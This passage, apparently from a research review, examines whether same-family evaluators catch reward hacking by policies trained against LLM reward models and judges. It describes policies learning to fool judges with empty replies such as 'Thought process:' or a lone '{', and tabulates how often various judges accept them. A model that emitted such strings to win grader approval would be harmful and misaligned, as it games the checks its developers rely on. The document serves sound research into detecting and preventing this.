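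The formula doesn't contain n, so the share should stay the same however many responses the reward model chooses from. The share is nearly constant in the data. On TL;DR, it is 27 percent at both n = 2 and n = 64 for the base size, and it moves from 43 to 47 percent for XL, the least stable case. The simple model seems to describe mild optimization quite well. But choosing among 64 draws from an unchanged policy amounts to only about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, and every candidate is something the starting policy would plausibly have written.

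The share of the false gain that siblings expose grows with model size on both tasks, which is mildly encouraging. On TL;DR, the gap that same-run siblings expose more than triples between base and XL, from 0.077 to 0.250. Larger models apparently diverge more when fine-tuned from different seeds. But these results cover only three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about current models. Eisenstein and colleagues also stress that the gap between same-run and separately pretrained models did not disappear with scale.

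They also found that, with 64 TL;DR summaries to choose from, two XL siblings from the same run agreed on the best one 43 percent of the time, while two separately pretrained models agreed 26 percent of the time. Chance agreement is under 2 percent. The 43 percent figure makes same-run siblings look more independent than they are, because a sibling that would have picked another summary still gives the chosen one a very high score.

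### What happens when the policy trains

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-64 does. During training on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was substantially lower for separately pretrained pairs than for pairs that shared a pretraining run.

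The fall in rank correlation is not a reliable warning of overoptimization, because rank correlation doesn't measure whether the models overrate the summaries. Two reward models can disagree about the order of five summaries and still overrate all five. The correlation may also have fallen because training made the policy's summaries more alike, leaving less real difference in quality for the models to agree about.

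The average scores are more informative, and the experiment used two outside evaluators to measure them. One was T5-XXL, a larger model in the same series as the reward models, fine-tuned on the same preference data. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a newer Google model that was only prompted and had no exposure to that data.

T5-XXL detected overoptimization in severe cases. When a single base-size reward model was used for training on HELPFULNESS, the T5-XXL score rose from 0.64 to 1.43 as the KL penalty fell from 0.3 to 0.1, then dropped to −0.35 at a penalty of 0.025. With single XL reward models, T5-XXL detected almost no overoptimization. At the weakest penalty, its score slipped from 2.32 to 2.25 on HELPFULNESS and was still rising on TL;DR. PaLM 2 detected more overoptimization when it compared the policies trained with XL reward models against the starting policy. Their win rates fell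 as they moved further from the starting policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward model can overestimate a policy. That is reasonable, but T5-XXL and PaLM 2 also differ in their base model and in how they score (T5-XXL outputs a number, while PaLM 2 compares two responses), so the result can't establish that the shared preference data caused the overestimate. PaLM 2 also doesn't count as a cross-family evaluator, since Google developed both T5 and PaLM.

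### Hacks that every relative rewarded

Some behaviors went undetected by every reward model in the family. Eisenstein and colleagues found five behaviors in which the trained policies had drifted far from both the starting policy and the preference data. They then tracked each behavior in policies trained against individual T5-large reward models from separate pretraining runs, and in policies trained against an ensemble that averaged the scores of all five models.

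On HELPFULNESS, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data are lists, but the rate rose to roughly 50 percent for the policies trained against three of the five reward models and for the policy trained against the ensemble. On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy doubled both the length of its summaries and the length of the longest passage it copied from the post. On XSUM/NLI, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid stating anything false.

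The lists are the most puzzling of these, because they are about as common among rejected responses in the preference data as among preferred ones. The data does show at least a slight preference for length and copying, which training then exaggerated. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that similarly trained reward models give different scores mainly to borderline responses, and that a policy can move toward responses unlike their training data, where they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

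These cases are worse for a developer with a sibling evaluator than the table of shares suggests. An average share of 47 percent could mean that a sibling detects about half of every exploit, or that it detects some exploits completely and misses others entirely. The lists and the long summaries suggest the second. A separately pretrained reward model that pushes its own policy toward lists is unlikely to give another policy a lower score for writing them. Counting lists and measuring length revealed the change without a second reward model.

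### Splitting the data instead of the seed

A year earlier, Bai and colleagues had tested another kind of sibling by training reward models on separate halves of the human comparisons. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each policy with evaluators of all seven sizes. In one set of runs every policy trained against a 52B reward model, and in the other each trained against a reward model of its own size.

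The evaluator's score began to fall behind the reward model's after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust, while policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52B evaluator.

Splitting the data between two reward models exposes errors that depend on which comparisons landed in which half, but misses errors from anything the models share, such as the labelers' tastes, the models that wrote the responses, and the pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this design may understate reward hacking because both reward models rest on the same pretraining data.

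An example from the same study shows an error that splitting would probably not expose. Bai and colleagues gave their preference models two human-written answers to a question about American elections. The models strongly preferred a fluent answer that got the number of electoral votes wrong over one that admitted not knowing. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models made this error because their training data contained only text written by language models, which is true of both halves of a split dataset.

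### Does disagreement between siblings point to errors?

The suspicion that a shared base model was the problem goes back to Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They wanted to reduce the number of human labels needed by collecting them only for the comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. Each member was a copy of the same pretrained language model with a freshly initialized final layer, trained on a different random half of the data. Choosing 4,096 comparisons this way worked no better than choosing them at random.

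To find out why, they trained a gold evaluator on the full set of human labels, trained new ensembles on labels from that evaluator, and compared the ensemble's disagreement on each example with its actual error. The members were usually right or wrong together. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13 percent of the variation in error.

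Gleave and Irving guessed that fine-tuning ensemble members from a single base model leaves them too similar, and proposed training several base models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues later did this, and it helped, but it was not enough because the members still shared hacks.

Reward models built on the same base do differ, sometimes by a lot. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained on one frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, even though only the heads could differ. Some of that spread may be harmless, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, and the heads could have different zero points while ranking every pair of responses identically. A developer who compares raw scores from two siblings could mistake such an offset for a sign of overoptimization.

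### Why ensembles of siblings sometimes work

Coste and colleagues found that combining sibling reward models greatly reduced overoptimization, which we would not expect if siblings shared most of their errors. They tested two cautious ways of combining scores from five reward models that differed only in seed: taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the scores. With best-of-n, both methods practically eliminated overoptimization, even at 12,500 samples per prompt. Final quality, as measured by the gold evaluator, was up to about 30 percent better than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 percent better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization also required a KL penalty, but one only a twentieth as strong as with a single reward model.

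This is evidence in favor of siblings. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one of the five models doesn't overrate the response, so changing the seed alone must have produced plenty of error that the models don't share.

Eisenstein and colleagues also built ensembles of five reward models from a single pretraining run, but gained less from them. They compared these with ensembles of five separately pretrained models. The difference was largest on HELPFULNESS with base-size reward models and a weak KL penalty of 0.025. T5-XXL scored the policy trained against a single reward model at −0.35. Averaging five same-run siblings raised this to 0.04, and averaging five separately pretrained models raised it to 1.22. In best-of-64 on TL;DR with XL models, where optimization is gentler, the win rates over the starting policy were much closer, at 85.3 percent for a single model, 87.3 percent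 for same-run siblings and 90.0 percent for separately pretrained models.

The source of the labels probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for HELPFULNESS and TL;DR. People have consistent tendencies, such as slightly preferring longer summaries, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn and exaggerate the same tendency. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a 7B reward model and simulated human disagreement by flipping a quarter of them at random. Random flips contain no consistent tendency to learn, and their effect on a small model may depend heavily on its seed, which would make the models less likely to share errors. The 7B model was also the gold evaluator, so errors it shared with the ensemble were not counted. The favorable result may therefore hold for random label noise but not for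 preferences that are consistent across the labels.

### Base model or preference data?

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) finds that pretraining still influences reward models, even though fine-tuning on preferences has grown in scale since T5. The study used ten leading open reward models, some derived from Meta's Llama and some from Google's Gemma, to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models tended to favor words about love and relationships.

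They then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma base, using the same preference data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed early in training, then leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Another team's models still showed a large difference after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

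A policy trained against a Llama-based reward model could raise its score by exploiting that model's preference for "freedom" over "love." A Llama-based sibling would tend to award the same extra points, and an evaluator built on Gemma would be less likely to. The preference isn't exactly a scoring error, though, and one-word answers are very different from the essays and code that policies write.

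*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It measures how often a model prefers one opening phrase over another when the response stays the same. Each base model had its own recognizable pattern of preferences before reward training, but the patterns converged afterward. The study attributes the remaining bias mainly to the training process.

The two findings are compatible if some biases come from the base model and others from the preference data. Changing only the base model would then expose only the biases that come from it. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that separately pretrained reward models all learned to score long summaries higher.

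### Have newer experiments repeated the test?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to score one policy trained by reinforcement learning with the reward model, a separate sibling, a cross-family evaluator and a trustworthy measure of quality. Several come close, but most leave out the sibling. They compare the training judge with outside judges, which shows whether a gain survives a change of family but not how much of the false gain a sibling would have caught. In one typical comparison, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) evaluates the final version of a caregiving agent with both the Qwen judge that supplied its training reward and DeepSeek-V3.2.

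Such comparisons give mixed results, some of them reassuring. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three small models to write step-by-step instructions and used its own judge, How2Judge, as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score them before and after training.

| Policy | Gain by How2Judge | Gain by GPT-5 | Gain by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
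| Olmo-3-7B | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

In five of the six comparisons, the gain is smaller under the outside judge, as expected if part of the improvement were false. But the judges also differ in strictness, so the smaller gains may partly reflect different scales. Gemini gave the untrained Qwen3-4B 15.7 points, while How2Judge gave it 30.3, and relative to those starting scores the gain is larger under Gemini.

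*DRT* (2026) found close agreement between a Qwen judge and judges from other model families. It trained a policy for 200 steps with the Qwen judge, and had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rescore answers saved at the start, middle and end. The rewards were highly correlated at all three points, and four complete training runs with different judges ended with average accuracies between 66.7 and 67.5 percent. The final accuracies are stronger evidence than the correlations, because the rescored rewards all included the same rule-based components, which would raise the correlations regardless of how the judges scored. The judges also had reference reasoning to compare against, so the policy had less room to mislead them than it would in an open-ended task.

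*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimized an agent's prompt, not its weights, using judges from the agent's own provider. On twelve held-out tasks, those judges measured a gain of 0.069, while an outside evaluator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, measured 0.129. A same-family evaluator can evidently understate a gain as well as inflate it. The in-family judges were also more lenient, often accepting sources that were merely on the right topic. They may therefore have given the original prompt too much credit, which would leave less improvement to measure.

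*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that human annotators preferred the trained policy somewhat less often than language-model judges did. The policy beat its starting version in 63.3 percent of comparisons and lost in 13.3 percent by majority vote of four language-model judges. It won 50.7 percent and lost 8.7 percent by majority vote of the human annotators, with more ties. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, but both groups favored the trained policy, so at least the direction of the gain was real.

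Using several model families in the reward has not always prevented hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for solving math problems was the average judgment of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral series. Accuracy rose at first and then declined while the average reward kept climbing. But the Qwen judge was the policy itself, so it changed during training. The average could have risen partly because the policy learned to approve of its own answers, so this result doesn't prove that the other three judges were hacked.

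The two recent studies that used sibling models did not compare same-family with cross-family evaluators. Afrin and Shihab drew no conclusion about the difference because both of their two-judge panels were DeBERTa pairs. The follow-up check by Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models. The reward models that the gold evaluator favored won 42 of 80 comparisons overall, with 17 of 40 at 4B and 25 of 40 at 14B.

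Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that sibling judges become less useful as optimization continues, which is when a developer needs them. Fine-tuning teaches a judge to score text like its training data. As a policy's outputs move away from that text, the judge may fall back on the preferences of its base model. Two judges with a common base would then agree more and more, whatever their fine-tuning had taught them. The falling rank correlations among the T5 models seem to be evidence against this, but those came from a different kind of reward model. Raychev and colleagues propose, but have not run, a test that compares their gold evaluator with the untuned 32B model it came from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training.

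## Does a larger, newer or retrained sibling notice what the reward model misses?

Most pairs of the T5 reward models differed only in their random seeds. A developer can usually choose a sibling that differs more from the reward model, such as another size, a later release or a copy fine-tuned for grading. The best evidence that this helps comes from judges that compare a policy's answer with a known correct answer, because their mistakes are easy to count.

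Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a failure that a sibling would probably have exposed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the trained model's response, and replied yes or no. By the end of training, 94 percent of the responses consisted entirely of "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90 percent of the responses as correct.

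Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five benchmarks with ten empty replies, including this phrase, a colon and a blank space. The table lists some of the judges, with the lowest and highest rates at which each accepted "Thought process:" across the benchmarks.

| Judge | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (the reward model) | 67% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 29% |
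| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 89% |

The 7B sibling rejected the phrase at least three quarters of the time on every benchmark, which is about as good as GPT-4o and far better than either Llama model. A developer who had rescored the policy with the sibling would have seen the score collapse, while one who had used a Llama model from outside the family would have seen nothing wrong. But if a policy had learned the same phrase from the 70B Llama judge, its 8B sibling would have missed it too.

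The 7B model's advantage depends on how the developer prompts it. When Zhao and colleagues asked it to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts, it accepted the phrase 90 percent of the time, up from 15 percent, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 58 percent of the time, up from 24 percent, on the harder MATH benchmark.

### Does a larger sibling catch more?

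Zhao and colleagues found that acceptance of empty replies rose, fell and rose again with model size across the Qwen2.5 series. The 0.5B model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's, so it was mostly rejecting answers regardless of whether they were correct. The 1.5B and 3B models accepted many more, the 7B and 14B models accepted few, and the rate rose again at 32B and 72B. Averaged over all ten replies and all five benchmarks, the 7B model accepted 12.6 percent and the 72B model 66.8 percent. On ordinary answers, though, the 72B model agreed with human graders more often than the 7B model did, so a developer choosing between them by that measure would have picked the one that accepted more empty replies.

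Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the policy's response. If so, hiding the question should lower the acceptance rate. Hiding it cut the 72B model's average acceptance rate from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On a benchmark of more open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

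Huang, Zeng and colleagues got a different ranking in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They tested judges on 471 math problems with 13 kinds of fake answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, commands to the grader and bare claims that the answer is correct. The table gives the average percentage of fake answers that judges from three related model series accepted. Qwen2.5-Math is a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for math, and R1-Distill is a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

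| Size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.2 | 23.7 | 12.3 |
| 7B | 3.7 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| 14B | 2.2 | not tested | 1.6 |
| 32B | 2.6 | not tested | 1.8 |
| 72B | 1.2 | 12.0 | not tested |

Here the 72B Qwen2.5 model is the most robust of its series instead of one of the worst. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues' prompt left out the question and told these judges to reject nonsensical answers. The fake answers also differed. Larger models in this table do better on average, but specialization matters more than size. The 72B math model accepts about twice as many fakes as the 1.5B general one.

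The averages also hide cases where the larger model did worse. The 32B Qwen2.5 model accepted 16.6 percent of the bare claims of correctness, while the 14B and 72B models accepted none. In the R1-Distill series, the 7B model accepted 42.9 percent of these claims and the 1.5B model 25.5 percent. A sibling of a different size may therefore reject what the reward model accepts, but the developer can't assume that the larger model will be the one to reject it.

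### Which flaw does a policy find?

A judge can have a dozen flaws that never matter because the policy never finds them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They took Huang and colleagues' 13 kinds of fake answer, added "Thought process:" as a fourteenth, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted one representative of each kind on the same 471 problems. They also measured how often the starting policy, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, wrote each kind. Multiplying the two gives what they call exposure:

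exposure = responses per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate

Exposure is the expected number of rewards a pattern receives per step at the start of training. In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy wrote a lone "{" 2.46 percent of the time, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted it on 69 percent of problems. The policy wrote "Thought process:" 0.66 percent of the time, and the judge accepted it on 86 percent.

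"{": 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 = 4.3

"Thought process:": 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 = 1.5

The policy exploited "{" first, even though the judge was more willing to accept the other reply.

Of the 36 main training runs, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. All 12 runs used hard questions, where few other responses earn a reward, so GRPO gives an accepted fake a larger advantage.

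The original policy wrote any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data containing them. In most runs, fake answers made up about a quarter of that data. Six further runs used only 3 to 3.8 percent, and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time. The policies in the two earlier studies had found "Thought Process:" and "{" without such fine-tuning, so the patterns are realistic.

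Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and similarly concluded that the harm an error does depends less on how often the verifier makes it than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. This helps a sibling evaluator because training pushes the policy to exploit the reward model's flaws, not the sibling's. A sibling with many flaws can still be useful if it rejects the particular exploit the policy has found.

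### A base model can check its own descendant

Fine-tuning a judge to grade better can also make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues had the 1.5B R1-Distill model grade answers, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. The resulting verifier was more accurate. On answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, it recognized 62 percent of the correct ones, compared with 49 percent for the base model, and the answers it accepted were also more often correct.

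They then trained a 7B policy with each model as a backup to the rule-based checker. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 steps, and the policy eventually ended up writing only a single "{" or long strings of random characters. With the base model, the two scores stayed close. In one failure, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy had written only "{". The verifier treated this as a set containing 0.3 and judged that set equivalent to the number.

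In Lyu and colleagues' audit, the fine-tuned verifier accepted the reply "{" on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent, while its base model accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. When they trained policies from the same three starting points on hard questions, the policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and its base in one. Yet the verifier was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9 percent against 93.3 percent for its base.

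In Huang and colleagues' failed run, the base model would have been a good check on the model fine-tuned from it. The base model rejects "{" 87 percent of the time, and on their tests it rejected about 79 percent of random strings, though the policy may have settled on strings that the base model handles worse than average. The fine-tuning data probably explains the new flaw, since it consisted of verdicts on ordinary attempts at math problems and gave the model little training on empty ones.

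Some of the difference may come from the prompts, though. In both studies, only the fine-tuned verifier saw the question, and only the base model's prompt warned about nonsensical answers. The gap between 63 and 13 percent therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, although a developer who just wants a working alarm may not care what caused it.

### Does a newer sibling catch more?

Two of the judges that Lyu and colleagues audited come from much later Qwen releases. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of problems, the word "True" on 0.4 percent, and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2 percent and a fake system message on 0.6 percent, but it accepted "{" on 84.7 percent, more often than the older Qwen2.5-7B did.

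In the runs against Qwen2.5-7B, this one flaw would have made Qwen3.6 miss the hack while the policy was exploiting "{", because Qwen3.6 would have scored the exploit even higher than the reward model did. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" in both runs. Once most responses to a question are "{", another pattern earns an above-average reward only if the judge accepts it more often than "{", and "Thought process:" met that condition. Qwen3.6 rejects this phrase 97 percent of the time, so it would have caught the hack at the end of training after missing it early on. Qwen3.8 would have caught it throughout.

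The table lists exploits that policies learned in the three studies and the chance that a sibling of the reward model would reject them. The percentages come from separate audits of the judges, because none of the studies used these siblings to rescore a hacked policy's outputs.

| Exploit | Reward model, and how often it accepts the exploit | Sibling | Sibling rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | Fine-tuned 1.5B verifier, 63% | Its base model | 87% |
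| "{" | Qwen2.5-7B, 69% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (newer) | 15% |
| "Thought process:" | Qwen2.5-7B, 86% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (newer) | 97% |
| "Thought process:" | Qwen2.5-72B, 67–91% | Qwen2.5-7B (smaller) | 76–96% |
| Bare claim to be correct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 78% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (larger) | 38% |
| Bare claim to be correct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 78% | Qwen2.5-1.5B (not specialized) | 88% |

Most of these siblings would have raised a clear alarm. The larger math model is a doubtful case, because it would have accepted 62 percent of the claims where the reward model accepted 78 percent, and a developer could put a gap of that size down to one judge being stricter. (The last two rows use averages over several wordings. For the exact wording that Lyu and colleagues seeded, the reward model's rate was 90 percent.)

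In the table, Qwen2.5-7B accepts "Thought process:" 86 percent of the time as a judge but rejects it at least 76 percent of the time as a sibling. The prompts and math problems differed between the two roles. An audit of a sibling therefore applies only to the prompt it used, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to repeat the audit.

### Can retraining make a sibling a better check?

Developers can also fine-tune a sibling specifically to reject empty answers. Zhao and colleagues began with an existing verifier that another team had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers. The grades came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had wrongly accepted "Thought Process:". Yet the verifier accepted only 1.1 percent of the empty replies on average, compared with 12.6 percent for its base model and 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. A model trained on another model's labels doesn't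 always inherit that model's flaws, at least when the labeled examples rarely trigger them.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with 20,000 extra examples, each the opening sentence of a solution, cut off before any real work and labeled wrong. Acceptance fell to 0.1 percent, even though none of the ten test replies appeared in the new data. Agreement with human graders on ordinary answers stayed about the same.

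Such training may fix only the weaknesses its developers know about. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that another team fine-tuned to reject exploits found by an automated search. This prevented every collapse of that kind in their training runs, but a fresh search still found replies that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. The remaining weaknesses are a serious problem for a reward model, because training pushes the policy toward them. They matter less for an evaluator, which goes wrong only if the policy happens to trigger one while exploiting something else.

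Whether a verifier writes out its reasoning may matter more than its size. Huang and colleagues tested xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Its 0.5B version accepted 0.1 percent of the fake answers. They suggest that a fake answer can mislead a verifier by influencing the reasoning it writes, as in the case of the set containing 0.3. When they used the 3B version to help train a policy, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

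### Why open-ended quality is harder

All of these exploits are crude. A person or a few lines of code could immediately detect a lone "{". Every question also had a known right answer, so a judge only had to notice that the response didn't contain it. The evidence also comes almost entirely from one model family. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

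More importantly, these flaws look like accidents of particular models. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek meant to teach a model that "{" is a good answer, and the acceptance rates vary erratically from one size or release to the next. Much of the error is therefore private, in the sense used earlier, and a second model from the same series has a fair chance of not making it.

A judge of essays or advice has no reference answer, so it relies on its learned preferences. Models in the same series may have learned the same preference from their pretraining text or human labels, much as the separately pretrained T5 models all came to reward long summaries. A larger or newer sibling might then have that preference just as strongly, or apply it more consistently. When Liu and colleagues trained policies on open-ended tasks against Qwen3 judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, the policies hacked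 judges of every size up to 14B.

Sometimes the judge's instructions are at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong verifiers applying a written list of criteria could favor responses that other judges, grading without the list, rated worse overall. A more capable sibling would misread fewer of the criteria, but it would still reward a response for meeting a list that leaves out something important.

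## How much more do models of one family make the same mistakes?

A model that judges essays may favor confident prose, as may other models in its family, but rival companies' models may favor it too. An evaluator from the reward model's own family is a worse check than one from outside it only if models in the same family share more errors than unrelated models do. Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of models, but almost always on ordinary answers and ratings that nobody had optimized against any of those models. Their results describe the error correlation before optimization, which can change once a policy begins exploiting the reward model.

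### Do relatives pick the same wrong answers?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers the multiple-choice answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It also covers 20 models' ratings, from 1 to 10, of how well résumés fit job descriptions.

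Each pair of models on the leaderboards is scored by how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Two models that both miss 1,000 questions and pick the same wrong option on 420 of them would score 0.42. Questions that either model got right don't count, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time on Helm, where every question has three wrong options, and 12.7 percent of the time on Hugging Face, where most have nine.

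The actual averages were 0.60 on Helm and 0.42 on Hugging Face. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement, holding the other features fixed. For the résumés, they labeled 450 pairings by hand and measured the correlation between two models' errors, where an error is the model's rating minus the human one.

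| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Correlation of rating errors |
| Chance level | 0.127 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added by same company | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Added by same base architecture | 0.076 | No data | No data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.086 |

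Models of the same family do make more of the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, two unrelated models agree 0.27 more than chance predicts, and sharing both a company and an architecture adds another 0.14, about half as much again. On Helm, unrelated models also agree 0.27 more than chance predicts, but sharing a company adds only 0.02, and accuracy has about six times that effect. So a developer who replaces an evaluator from the same family with an equally capable one from another family removes some of the shared error but leaves most of it.

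The measure covers only the mistakes that accurate models still make, so this finding is not a reason to use weak evaluators. It also doesn't show whether two models fail on the same questions. A second calculation, which covers every question that at least one of the two models got wrong, is more encouraging. Two unrelated Helm models of average accuracy gave the same answer to only 24 percent of those questions, and being from the same company added 2.6 points. On the rest, their disagreement would have revealed that at least one of them was wrong.

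The résumé ratings are closest to what a reward model does, and in them the family effect nearly disappears. If the correlations carried over to the (1 − ρ) formula, an evaluator from another company would reveal about 35 percent of the overstatement, and one from the same company about 33 percent. Evaluators from other companies may do somewhat better than 35 percent, because mistakes in the human labels also count as shared error. The regression's 95 percent interval for the company effect is −0.003 to 0.046, but the real uncertainty is larger because each model appears in 19 pairs.

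### Does the family effect hold in other tasks?

The difference varies a good deal. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Whether models answered the same question correctly had a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Questions that are hard for every model raise both correlations, but they can't easily explain why the correlation is higher within a family.

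*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of other pairs. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. In this task, switching to a different model removed a fair amount of shared error, but choosing one from another family had no measurable added benefit.

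*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested whether a second model could improve on a 27B Qwen judge's verdicts. Contrary to expectation, the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family resembled the 27B Qwen's more closely than those of a 9B Qwen did. The second model helped most when its errors overlapped least with the first judge's, and they overlapped least when one model was hesitant and the other decisive. With six set-ups and two different judges, this is only suggestive, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that capable models from different companies make similar mistakes.

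*Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B misleading cues, such as appeals to authority, and had a second model audit its answers. An auditor from the same family raised accuracy under the authority cue from 66.5 to 74.0 percent. GPT-4o did better than the same-family auditor on three of the four types of cue. This could be because GPT-4o's weaknesses differ from Qwen's or because it has fewer of them, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

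Even when models in a family tend to make the same mistakes, individual models can be exceptions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, grouped 37 models by the wrong answers they shared on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Anthropic's models formed a group, and so, broadly, did Meta's Llama models. But the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B resembled no other model, although its base model and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, showed nothing unusual. A developer who used it to check another Llama would have had an unusually independent evaluator, but could not have known this from its name.

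In other cases, unrelated models can make strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other work and may not involve comparable questions.

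### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Counting shared wrong answers ignores how confident the models were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that includes confidence and corrects for accuracy. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

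Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products, then averaging over the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

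Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' average probabilities for the right answer. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that have two options each.

| Question | Model 1's probabilities for A and B | Model 2's probabilities for A and B | Right answer | Chance of agreeing |
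|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | A | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | B | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

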